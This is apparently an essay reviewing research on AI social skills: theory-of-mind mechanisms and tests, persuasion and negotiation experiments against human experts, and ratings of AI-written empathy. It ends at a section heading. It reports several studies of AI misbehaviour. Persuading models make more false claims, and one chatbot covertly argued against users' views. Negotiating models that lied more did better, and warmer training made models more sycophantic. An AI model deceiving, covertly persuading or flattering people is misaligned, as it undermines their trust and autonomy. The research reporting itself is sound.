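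Sahin and colleagues did this, mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small model whose internal workings anyone can inspect. It processes text in 48 successive layers. Each layer contains 40 attention heads, which are components that pass on information from earlier text. The researchers wanted to know which of these 1,920 heads make the model output "Elm Avenue".

They used pairs of stories that differ in one respect only. Take these two:

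- Bob moves the truck from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane while Alice is away. She will look on Elm Avenue, and her belief is out of date.
- Bob moves the truck from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue while Alice watches. She will look on Elm Avenue, and her belief is up to date.

The answer is the same in both stories, so they differ only in whether Alice's belief matches the world. The researchers ran the model on the story with the outdated belief, recorded the output of one head, and inserted it at the same point while the model processed the story in which Alice watches. If the head carries the information that Alice's belief is out of date, the model should now lean towards Juniper Lane, the truck's old location in that story. Juniper Lane is the wrong answer to both stories, so the head cannot simply have passed on the name of a street.

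They measured the lean with the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next word:

effect of a head = (Juniper − Elm, after the swap) − (Juniper − Elm, before the swap)

Suppose the model gives Elm Avenue a score of 10 and Juniper Lane a score of 6 before the swap, a difference of −4. After the swap the scores are 9 and 7, a difference of −2. The head's effect is then +2, a push towards Juniper Lane.

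The heads with large effects were mostly in layers 29 to 35. Sahin and colleagues call them divergence heads because they respond when a belief diverges from reality. The researchers then used pairs of stories in which both beliefs are out of date but the street names are swapped, so that only the answer differs. This time the important heads, which fetch the answer and are called retrieval heads, were mostly in layers 36 to 46. When two stories differed both in the answer and in whether the belief was out of date, the sum of a head's two separate effects predicted its combined effect almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.98). A second model, Gemma-2-27B, showed the same pattern.

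The divergence heads are not specific to beliefs. In one variant of the story, a photographer takes a picture of the truck on Elm Avenue before Bob moves it, and the model is asked where the truck is in the photograph. The photograph can be out of date, but it has no beliefs. Another variant used a few lines of Python code. The command `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy of a list, which stays the same when the original changes, like Alice's memory after she has driven away. The command `b = a` only gives the same list a second name, so any change shows up under both names, as if Alice had stayed to watch.

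Largely the same heads were responsible in all three cases. Their effects in the belief stories correlated at 0.87 with their effects in the Python code and at 0.76 with those in the photograph stories. The researchers also extracted the "out of date" signal from the photograph stories and added it to the model's activity while it read about Alice. This changed its answers slightly more than the belief stories' own signal did, and the signal from Python code was 75% as strong. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. On Python code, the belief signal had 36% of the effect of the code's own signal.

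Finally, the researchers tested how the two groups of heads work together. In stories with a false belief, the retrieval heads normally attend mostly to the truck's old location. When the researchers removed the "out of date" signal, these heads attended more to the new location. Adding the signal to stories in which Alice's belief was true switched the heads to the old location. The divergence heads seem to determine which version of the facts the retrieval heads use.

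This makes memorisation unlikely, since remembering how the story of Sally and Anne ends would not help a model with Python lists. The researchers also found no part of the model that deals only with minds. Human brains seem to differ, because one region, the right temporoparietal junction, responds much more strongly to false beliefs than to outdated photographs.

It may not matter to an employer whether a model has a special mechanism for minds, as long as it keeps track of who knows what. But a mechanism that compares a record with reality should help only when the answer depends on that comparison, so it would not help a model work out what somebody wants. This fits the results of Muchovej and colleagues, whose model was far more consistent about beliefs than about desires. However, they tested a different model, and nobody has checked whether the findings are connected.

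Some evidence also suggests that a general ability to track information does not fully explain the models' performance. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025) tested models on new stories generated by a program and found that most were better at tracking the state of the world than what characters believed about it. Some models also reasoned more accurately about a person than about an object, which would be unexpected if they treated the two in the same way.

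Sahin and colleagues are cautious about generalizing their findings, which come from two 2024 models, three story templates and a single change in each story. They did not test characters who receive several pieces of news in a row, beliefs about beliefs, or the kind of complicated story on which GPT-4o scored 9%. The models may also use other mechanisms, including some specific to beliefs, that the method did not detect.

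### Acting on what another person knows

Employees have to work out what a customer believes without being asked, and then act on it. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested nine models that can interpret pictures as well as text, using a task that separates working out what someone believes from acting on it.

The model sees a small, a medium and a large block on a table. A director stands on the far side, and a partition hides the large block from him. He asks the model to move the largest block. He must mean the medium one, since it is the largest he can see. The results table shows how many of 12 such scenes each model got right when the researchers asked what the director could see, when they gave only the instruction, and when they asked about his view before giving the instruction.

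| Model | Says what the director sees | Moves the right block | Moves the right block after a question about his view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10 | 0 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

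Most of the models could identify what the director saw but didn't use that information when following instructions. On 78% of the direct instructions, they chose the block he couldn't see. The seven models that also took a version without hidden blocks each got at least 11 of 12 right, which shows that they could interpret the word "largest".

Adults make this mistake too. In a related experiment with real objects, adults reached for the hidden one 24% of the time and young children 52%. The models also had to answer without reasoning step by step. Five of them either already had perfect scores or got at least eight more of the 12 scenes right once a question drew their attention to the director's view, so these models seem to have more trouble using the information than getting it.

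The same nine models then described short silent animations in which two triangles move as if one were coaxing or mocking the other, for example. On a scale from 0 to 5 for how much intention a description attributes to the triangles, the models averaged 2.3, compared with 4.3 for non-autistic adults and 2.9 for autistic adults. Gemini 3.5 Flash came closest to the non-autistic adults, although it had made the childlike mistake in every scene with the blocks. Gemini 3.0 Pro, which had made no mistakes with the blocks, was closer to the autistic adults. A model's score on one test of theory of mind is therefore a poor predictor of its score on another.

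The triangle results call for some caution because the models saw each animation as 16 still frames in a single picture. When four of the models took the test again with the frames in reverse order, their scores barely changed. The models probably weren't following the movement very well, which would make it hard to see any intention in it.

In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language models play a coordination game. Both players see the same four words and have to pick the same one without communicating. Each player also has a profession. For example, a chef and a gardener might see the words "oven", "spade", "basil" and "house".

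If each knows the other's profession, "basil" is the natural choice because it suits both. If the chef knows the other player is a gardener, but the gardener knows nothing about the chef, the chef should pick "spade", because the gardener can only go by his own profession and knows that the chef knows it. If neither knows anything about the other, the researchers expect both to ignore their professions and settle on "house".

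Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two situations. Most of the other 13 models, nearly all of them small with openly available weights, scored only 20% to 30% when one player knew more than the other. When neither player knew anything, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless instructed to think about what the other player knew. The typical mistake was to treat private knowledge as shared. All the players were language models, so we don't know how well people would have done. Reasoning of the form "I know that you don't know" is not easy for people either.

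### Do better scores make a model more helpful?

If theory of mind makes someone good with people, a model that gets better at it should become a better assistant. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* They used four methods that had raised scores on theory-of-mind tests. Two change only the instructions, for example by telling the model to take the user's perspective. The other two are fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. They used all four on Llama and all but reinforcement learning on GPT-4o.

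None of the methods gave a statistically significant improvement on tasks with a definite goal, such as solving maths problems with a user, writing code or editing documents. The best overall gain on the maths, physics and moral reasoning problems was 0.25 percentage points, from about 83%. The only significant change on these problems was a 6.55-point drop in Llama's physics score after fine-tuning.

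Results for emotional support were mixed. Telling GPT-4o to think ahead about the user's situation raised its average rating in simulated counselling conversations from 7.37 to 7.58, with gains in listening, empathy and safety. Telling Llama to take the user's perspective helped a little, but reinforcement learning lowered its ratings for ethical conduct by 0.35 points on one set of conversations and 0.40 on another.

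One hundred people then chatted with several versions of one of the two models about a problem that mattered to them, such as a job crisis, and ranked the replies without knowing which version wrote them. They slightly preferred the versions with special instructions, but the differences were not significant. A gain of 0.2 points may be too small for people to notice in three rounds of conversation.

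These results show that a method can raise test scores without making the model noticeably better to work with. Theory of mind may still be useful to an assistant, because GPT-4o already had a good deal of it and nobody compared the model with a version that had none.

### What an employer would pay for

The US database that Frey and Osborne used in 2013 defines social perceptiveness as noticing how others react and understanding why they react that way. Nearly all of the tests above measure the second skill. The story about the dismissed colleague states that he is crying, and the story about Alice states what she saw, so a language model doesn't have to notice either for itself.

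This matters less in jobs where people put their problems in writing, such as answering complaints by email. The customer supplies most of the facts, and the employee has to work out what the customer believes and which reply will help. Written tests are fairly similar to that work. Employers also use these tests to choose between job applicants, and Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues (2024) found that models can beat people on them, in *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*. But employers trust the tests because applicants who do well on them tend to behave well at work. Nobody has established the same link for models, and Gong and colleagues' findings are a reason not to assume it.

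Teachers and nurses have to notice things that nobody has put into words. Schlegel and colleagues cite work in which software recognises emotions from video, sound and text as accurately as people do. *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes* (2026) reports that the model has an advanced ability to infer mental states from pictures of faces, although it made different kinds of mistakes from people when the faces were upside down. But naming the emotion in a picture is easier than noticing mid-lesson that a usually talkative student has gone quiet, and then deciding whether to say anything.

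Employers also pay for what workers learn about particular people over time. A good account manager remembers that one client hates surprises and that another often agrees to things and then cancels. The tests described here cannot measure this kind of knowledge because they use single stories, one-off games or, at most, three rounds of conversation.

Employers care about results, such as whether the student learns or the client stays. A company would learn more about whether a model can handle its complaints from a trial than from any score on a false-belief task. It could send half of its complaints to the model and half to its staff for a few months, then compare how many customers complained again and how many left.

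## Can machines persuade and negotiate as well as people?

In their 2013 forecast, Frey and Osborne counted persuasion and negotiation among the social skills that protect a job from automation. Both are easier to score than an understanding of other minds, because success depends on what the other person does next. A persuader succeeds if somebody changes their mind, signs a petition or gives money, and a negotiator succeeds if the terms are good.

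In typed conversations, the best models of 2025 and 2026 changed more minds than debating champions or professional canvassers did. There have been fewer experiments on negotiation, but in those, a leading model did at least as well as trained business students. Most of these studies involved a single short exchange between strangers, and researchers usually paid the participants.

### From a draw to a clear lead

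The early comparisons were close. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Gallotti and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents, human and machine, received personal details about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. With these details, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64.4% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. Without them, it did no better than people, according to Gizmodo's *AI Gets Really Good at Debating When It Knows Who You Are*. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled the existing studies and found practically no overall difference in persuasiveness between models and people.

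Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026) tested newer models against much stronger human opponents between October 2025 and May 2026. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted about it for around 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or a model. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinions, compared with a non-political chat, and how much further the models moved them.

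| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | Models' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Prizes of up to £1,000 gave the human experts good reason to try hard. The tournament had 1,154 entrants. The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues themselves and had about eight paid hours to research them. Even so, no individual had a higher estimated effect than the models' average.

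These results measure ability, since the participants didn't know what they were talking to. But knowing that it's an AI may not protect people much. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested models that argued for a candidate in the American, Canadian and Polish elections. The conversations shifted preferences more than video adverts typically do, although participants knew that an AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia.

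### What does the persuading?

The models' lead may come from their much faster writing rather than a better understanding of people. An elite debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while a model produced 294 words almost at once. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore made the models wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep to about 55 words. They compared the models with 43 of the debaters, who had since spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coached debaters were still 4.1 points behind the models at full speed, but level with the slowed models.

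Longer replies have room for more facts. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. This is only a correlation, and slowing the models also made participants feel less understood and enjoy the chat less. But their ratings of the arguments and of how much they learned fell almost twice as much.

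Better evidence on causes comes from an earlier experiment with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, varied several possible causes separately:

- Tailoring the conversation to the participant added about 0.4 points on average, and never more than one.
- Telling a model to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the instruction was simply to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques that rely less on facts, such as appealing to the participant's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction.
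- Training for persuasion added 2.3 points to models with openly available weights. The researchers trained a reward model to predict changes of opinion, and it picked the most promising of at least 12 draft replies. For commercial models the gain was only about 0.6 points.
- Ten times as much computing power in the initial training went with a gain of 1.6 points.

The first result seems to conflict with the debates, where personal details took machines from matching people to outperforming them, but the much larger experiment gives a better idea of how much tailoring usually adds. Salvi and colleagues had only 900 participants spread over 12 conditions, and their estimate of the increase in odds ranged from 26% to 161%.

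Models made less accurate claims when told to argue from facts. Fact-checking software rated 62% of the claims by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o as accurate under that instruction, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the combinations of model, training and instructions that persuaded best, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. The falsehoods themselves do not seem to have helped persuade people. When the researchers told one Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

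Participants seldom noticed false claims. In the later experiments with expert persuaders, the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied. A company that is liable for what its sales staff tell customers would have to weigh the cost of such errors against any extra sales.

The slowed models drew with the debaters, so it is doubtful that models are better than experts at choosing what to say. But a draw with coached debating champions is still impressive, and employers have no reason to slow a model down.

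### From opinions to actions

Salespeople and fundraisers need people to act, which takes more than changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked models to get British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

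The number of facts does not explain this success. Arguing from facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, which it raised by 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies raised signatures the most, by 23.7 points. Models changed opinions mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, and gained signatures mainly among those who already did. A model that is better than others at changing opinions therefore won't necessarily sell more.

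In the test closest to a real job, Claude Opus 4.6 competed against 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. Each participant could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence. However, the canvassers had to type to strangers instead of speaking to them, which was unfamiliar, and the sums were small.

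### Getting people to listen

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect on donations.

People also have to join the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and 3,160 people used it for everyday purposes. For some of them, it quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's opinions by 0.36 standard deviations.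 On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to shifts of roughly 1 and 21 percentage points.

Part of the reason is that 40% of the stealth group never saw basic income mentioned. If the chatbot had no effect on them, the average effect on the other 60% was 0.034/0.6, or about 0.06 standard deviations, still only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. This comparison somewhat overstates the open conversation's advantage, because the researchers measured its effect straight afterwards. But it suggests that passing remarks have little effect. Much of a canvasser's job is getting strangers to stop and listen, and most persuasion experiments leave that out by paying people to listen.

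### Changing beliefs without talking

People also influence each other by what they do. An estate agent who shows a house only on sunny afternoons changes what buyers believe about it. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (June 2026), Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues tested whether models can plan this kind of influence. They gave a model a list of beliefs that characters should end up with, and let it move characters and objects between rooms. To make Olivia wrongly believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen, for example, the model could bring her into the kitchen while the machine is there, send her away and then move the machine.

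GPT-5 completed about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the 40 human participants. On the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, it succeeded in 350, compared with 209 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every model was better at creating true beliefs than false ones, as were people. GPT-5 was about as good at acting in a situation as at answering questions about it, unlike the models that correctly identified what the director could see but moved the wrong block. However, the characters in this test were easy to manage because they went wherever the model sent them without questioning why.

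### Bargaining over money and jobs

A negotiator's result depends on what each side could get elsewhere. Suppose a seller has another offer of $100,000 for a building, and the buyer could get an equally good building for $120,000. Any price in between leaves both better off, so they have $20,000 to divide, which negotiation teachers call the pie. At a price of $108,000, the seller gains $8,000, or 40% of the pie, and the buyer gains $12,000, or 60%.

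*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 took an average of 60.3% of the surplus in 68 negotiations over a property sale with students at an elite American business school. The negotiations took place at the end of the students' negotiation course. The students were always the sellers, though, so the role may have contributed to the gap.

The second exercise was a negotiation over a job offer with several terms, where each side could increase the deal's total value by giving way on terms that mattered less to it. The researchers gave GPT-5 extra software to track what the other side wanted and plan its moves, while the students had just had lessons in this type of negotiation. Across 40 negotiations, the students took 53.8% of the total value, a lead small enough to be due to chance.

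Other models have bargained less well. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), small OpenAI models such as GPT-4.1-mini often revealed the lowest price they would accept, despite instructions not to. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with 216 people in trading games. The models made cautious offers, but groups of models gained about as much in total as groups of people. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that models worked out early what the other side wanted but did not reliably use this to get something in return.

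### Reputation and repeated dealings

When Zhu and colleagues had language models negotiate with each other, the models that lied more than their opponents tended to take a larger share. Those that earned a better reputation, as rated by another language model, tended to take a smaller one. Lying has no later consequences in a single negotiation, but a company that lies to a supplier it wants to deal with again next year could lose that supplier.

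Being known as a machine may also lead to worse deals. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people bargained in groups of three over how to divide 12 points, and any two could make a deal. The screen labelled some players as AI, but all of them were human. In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18% less, mostly because they got worse terms in the deals they joined. Since every player was human, the gap came from the label rather than from any difference in bargaining ability between people and machines. The gap did not clearly shrink over ten rounds with the same partners, and there was little sign that describing the AI as acting for a person helped.

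Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, used a real GPT-based agent and also found that people offered it less than they offered other people. But participants were more willing to accept an unfair offer from the agent if its earnings might go to another person.

Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate, according to MIT Sloan (2026). Their suppliers come back year after year and remember how the last deal went. The experiments with real models lasted at most a few rounds, or gave people a new opponent each time, so they don't show whether a model would keep those suppliers.

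## Why do readers rate AI-written empathy above human empathy?

Comfort is harder to measure than success in sales or negotiation, because it doesn't produce a signed contract or an agreed price. Researchers usually show people a reply to somebody in trouble and ask how caring and understanding it seems. These ratings measure perceived empathy, which doesn't depend on whether the writer feels anything.

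Readers who don't know who wrote a reply usually find language models' replies more empathic than those of doctors, crisis responders and other people. The Topol Review, a technology plan that the British government commissioned for its health service, had concluded in 2019 that empathy and compassion were essential human skills "that AI cannot replicate". *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) compared that conclusion with 15 later studies, 13 of which favoured AI.

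Readers seem to rate AI-written replies as more empathetic partly because these replies almost always restate the problem and validate the person's feelings, while human replies often don't. But most raters have been bystanders judging a single written reply, and the AI advantage seems less certain when the human writer knows the person in distress.

### What a written reply can show

Psychologists use "empathy" to mean several things. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, the psychologist Mark Davis asks researchers to say which one they mean. Suppose a woman writes to a friend that her dog has died. The friend understands her feelings if he sees that she is grieving, and perhaps that she feels guilty for calling the vet so late. He shares them if her message makes him sad too. He feels compassion if he wants to make things easier for her.

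Readers can tell whether the writer of a reply understood them, because they can check the reply against what they feel. If it gently mentions guilt they only hinted at, the writer noticed the hint. Readers can also see an offer of help, though not the motive behind it. But they can't tell whether the writer shares their feelings, because "I'm heartbroken for you" is just as easy to type when it is false.

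People can feel a great deal for a friend and still write a clumsy reply. The 2026 study *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* describes this as a "silent empathy effect". Based on nearly 17,000 messages that people wrote to conversation partners in difficulty, it found that how empathic people were by disposition was unrelated to how well they expressed empathy.

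In health care, empathy usually means understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, a plan for a review of the field, argues that AI could plausibly meet this definition without feeling anything.

### The blind comparisons

The best-known early result comes from Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*. They took 195 medical questions that volunteer doctors had answered on a Reddit forum and put them to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) in December 2022. Health professionals compared the replies without knowing their source. They preferred ChatGPT's in 78.6% of evaluations, and rated 45.1% of its replies as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'.

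One person was afraid of going blind after splashing bleach in an eye. The doctor wrote that it sounded as if they would be fine, advised flushing the eye and gave the number for Poison Control. ChatGPT wrote that it was sorry to hear about the accident, explained how to rinse the eye, listed the symptoms that would need a doctor and added that blindness was unlikely. The raters scored the doctor's reply 2.33 out of 5 for empathy and ChatGPT's 4.67.

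The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage because they were answering strangers for free, and their replies averaged 52 words, compared with 211 for ChatGPT's. The raters were also co-authors of the paper, which could have influenced their judgement even though they didn't know who had written each reply.

In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) compared GPT-4 with human writers chosen for their empathy. Across four experiments, 556 people read replies to short accounts of happy and unhappy experiences. The replies came from GPT-4, the five most compassionate of ten online writers, or five trained volunteers at a Toronto crisis line. When participants didn't know the source, they chose GPT-4's reply over the selected writers' 68% of the time and over the crisis responders' 74% of the time.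 GPT-4's lead was larger for unhappy experiences. But the crisis responders had trained to help people by telephone, so writing replies wasn't their usual work.

*Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 with advice columnists, who write for a living. It used six readers' letters to the Swedish newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* and the answers that the newspaper's mental health experts had published. GPT-4 answered the same letters with access to 20 other columns. The 43 licensed clinicians who rated the answers guessed the author correctly only 45% of the time. They gave GPT-4 higher scores for emotional empathy and for the drive to help, but the differences in scientific quality and in understanding were not statistically significant.

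The questionnaire defined emotional empathy as sharing and understanding other people's feelings as if they were one's own. No text can prove that its writer does this, so the clinicians, who gave the model the higher score, must have been rating the impression the text made. The study was small, and a single expert wrote two-thirds of the human answers.

### How large is the lead?

Howcroft and colleagues pooled 13 healthcare studies, all of which had tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Because the studies used different rating scales, they expressed each result as a standardized difference:

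d = (average AI rating − average human rating) / standard deviation of the ratings

The effect size d is the gap between the average AI and human ratings, measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely the ratings spread. The pooled d was 0.87. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the chance that a randomly chosen AI reply outscores a randomly chosen human one is Φ(d/√2), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. For a d of 0.87, that chance is about 73%.

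AI's lead may be smaller outside health care. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) cites a pooled effect size of 0.54 from the review *AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026). That corresponds to about a 65% chance that a randomly chosen AI response is rated above a randomly chosen human one.

The results behind these averages also vary widely. In Howcroft and colleagues' analysis, GPT-4 led by 2.08 in a study of patients' complaints, while dermatologists beat GPT-3.5 by 0.99. GPT-4's pooled lead was 1.03, and GPT-3.5's was 0.51, which was not statistically significant.

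Patients in the emergency eye unit of a Croatian hospital found their doctors' explanations more empathic than those of a newer model, GPT-5. In *Patients Prefer Human Empathy, but Not Always Human Wording*, Samardzic, Curkovic and colleagues (2025) asked 129 patients to rate two unlabelled explanations of their own diagnosis and treatment, one by the doctor who had treated them and one by GPT-5. The patients were about evenly split on which they preferred overall. The model's instructions asked for a warm tone but also imposed a strict format, with headings for therapy and warning signs and no closing remark, which left little room for comforting language. However, the doctors' texts still scored higher on empathy when the researchers put them into the same layout.

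The table gives the AI's lead on scales from 1 to 5.

| Study | Model | Human writers | Raters | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ayers and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Doctors on a public forum | Health professionals | 1.50 |
| Ovsyannikova and colleagues, first experiment | GPT-4 | Selected online writers | Online participants | 0.58 |
| Ovsyannikova and colleagues, third experiment | GPT-4 | Crisis responders | Online participants | 0.83 |
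| Franke Föyen and colleagues, emotional empathy | GPT-4 | Newspaper experts | Clinicians | 0.40 |
| Samardzic and colleagues | GPT-5 | Treating eye doctors | The doctors' own patients | −0.33 |

### Length, haste and fatigue

Longer replies can cover more of what a person said, and readers may take length as a sign of effort. *Empathy AI in healthcare* reports that length predicts ratings of compassion. Howcroft and colleagues describe a study of questions about breast reconstruction in which ChatGPT's full replies scored significantly higher than the clinicians', but its brief replies did not.

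Ayers and colleagues tried to account for the difference in length by looking only at the longest quarter of the doctors' replies. Raters still preferred ChatGPT's replies 62% of the time. But the longest quarter included replies as short as about 62 words, so most of them were probably still much shorter than ChatGPT's.

Gueorguieva and colleagues provide a better test. They hired people with a background in psychology to answer 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support, and gave the same posts to three models. GPT-4 Turbo's replies averaged 234 words, the same as the human replies, while Llama 3.1's averaged 147 and Qwen2.5's averaged 166. All three models' replies scored between 4.14 and 4.20 for empathy, compared with 3.71 for the human replies. Length probably explains some of the models' lead in the early studies, but models can score higher without writing longer replies.

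Haste is a plausible explanation for the lower ratings of the doctors on Reddit, but it doesn't explain well those of the Swedish columnists, whose answers had a median length of 834 words. Lack of effort doesn't seem to be the main problem either. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that paying people to write better replies did not narrow the gap with AI.

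In the University of Toronto's *ChatGPT perceived to be more empathetic than human crisis responders*, Ovsyannikova, who has volunteered on a crisis line, points to fatigue. "AI doesn't get tired," she says, whereas constantly expressing empathy can wear caregivers out. Fatigue could matter a lot at the end of a night shift, but it explains little of her own results. Each human writer answered only ten prompts, and the selected online writers, who didn't do this work for a living, scored about as well as the crisis responders. A study of fatigue would need to compare replies from the beginning and end of real shifts.

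### A formula that people like

Gueorguieva and colleagues also examined what the replies contained. They defined ten tactics, such as paraphrasing, validating feelings, giving advice, asking questions and describing a similar experience of one's own, and marked where each occurred. Most of the models' replies followed the same sequence:

1. The reply may open with an expression of sympathy, such as "I'm really sorry to hear that".
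2. It restates the problem and says that the person's feelings are understandable, in either order and sometimes more than once.
3. It may add some encouragement.
4. It gives advice and information, and links them back to the person's situation.
5. It returns to reassurance, and often to more advice.

This template matched 83% to 90% of the replies by the three models and 40% of those by the people with a psychology background. In a second set of 1,000 posts, it matched 60% to 83% of the replies by GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3, but only 6% of popular replies by Reddit users. The Reddit users talked about their own experiences in 68% of their replies. Replies by the first three models never did this and rarely included questions.

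In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) re-examined the replies that Ayers and colleagues had collected. ChatGPT's replies contained more validation and more signs of active listening than the doctors' replies, and seemed less hurried.

These studies show that the template and high ratings go together, but not that the template causes the ratings. Ovsyannikova and colleagues found that readers' sense of being understood, validated and cared for by a reply accounted for part of GPT-4's lead in compassion ratings. However, the same readers gave both sets of ratings, so readers who simply liked a reply may have rated it higher on both. Researchers could test the template by adding a paraphrase and a sentence of validation to human replies, keeping their length constant, and seeing whether the gap closes.

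In the Association for Psychological Science's article, the psychologist Mark Thornton suggests how models could have arrived at such a formula. He compares their replies to a contest at a 1906 livestock fair, where hundreds of people guessed a cow's weight. The average guess was closer than most individual guesses because errors in different directions cancelled out. A model that learns from millions of attempts to comfort somebody could similarly lose the awkward habits of individual writers. On this view, models learn the skill from people, although few people show it so reliably.

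Preference training probably raises AI's empathy ratings too. If raters choose replies that open with sympathy and validation, the model will learn to write them. The experiments then ask similar people to judge similar replies, so they measure something close to what the model was trained to do. None of these experiments isolates this effect, which would require comparing the same model before and after preference training.

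In the study that described silent empathy, practising with language models improved participants' replies, which independent raters then judged more empathic. Some of the human disadvantage is therefore a lack of writing skill, which practice can reduce.

### Do the replies flatter?

A model that has learned what raters like may also have learned to flatter, which researchers call sycophancy. If a man describes shouting at his sister, the model could acknowledge that his anger is understandable, or it could tell him he was right to shout, having heard only his account. He may find either reply supportive, and a single question about empathy wouldn't distinguish between them.

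Some evidence links warmth to flattery. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), who found that training models to be warmer also made them more sycophantic. Gueorguieva and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people who talk to flattering chatbots may become more extreme and more certain in their views.

But flattery probably doesn't explain all of the models' lead. Most raters were reading replies to someone else, so they weren't the ones being flattered. Questions about a swallowed toothpick or bleach in an eye also leave little room for flattery. And the health professionals who rated ChatGPT's replies as more empathetic than the doctors' also thought the information was better. They rated it good or very good in 78.5% of ChatGPT's replies, compared with 22.1% of the doctors'.

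Bystanders may still reward agreement, because they too hear only one side of the story. To measure this, researchers could use letters in which the writer is clearly at fault, such as one from a man who wants comfort after reading his wife's private messages. Raters would compare replies that excuse him with equally kind replies that tell him to apologise. If the replies that excuse him scored higher for empathy, raters would be rewarding flattery. Researchers could then ask a second group which reply would help him more.

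Thornton and the psychologist Desmond Ong worry about this in practice. Friends and therapists sometimes disagree with people, and Ong argues that human connection requires such feedback. Part of a counsellor's job is to say things that a client would rate poorly at the time.

### When the reader is the person in distress

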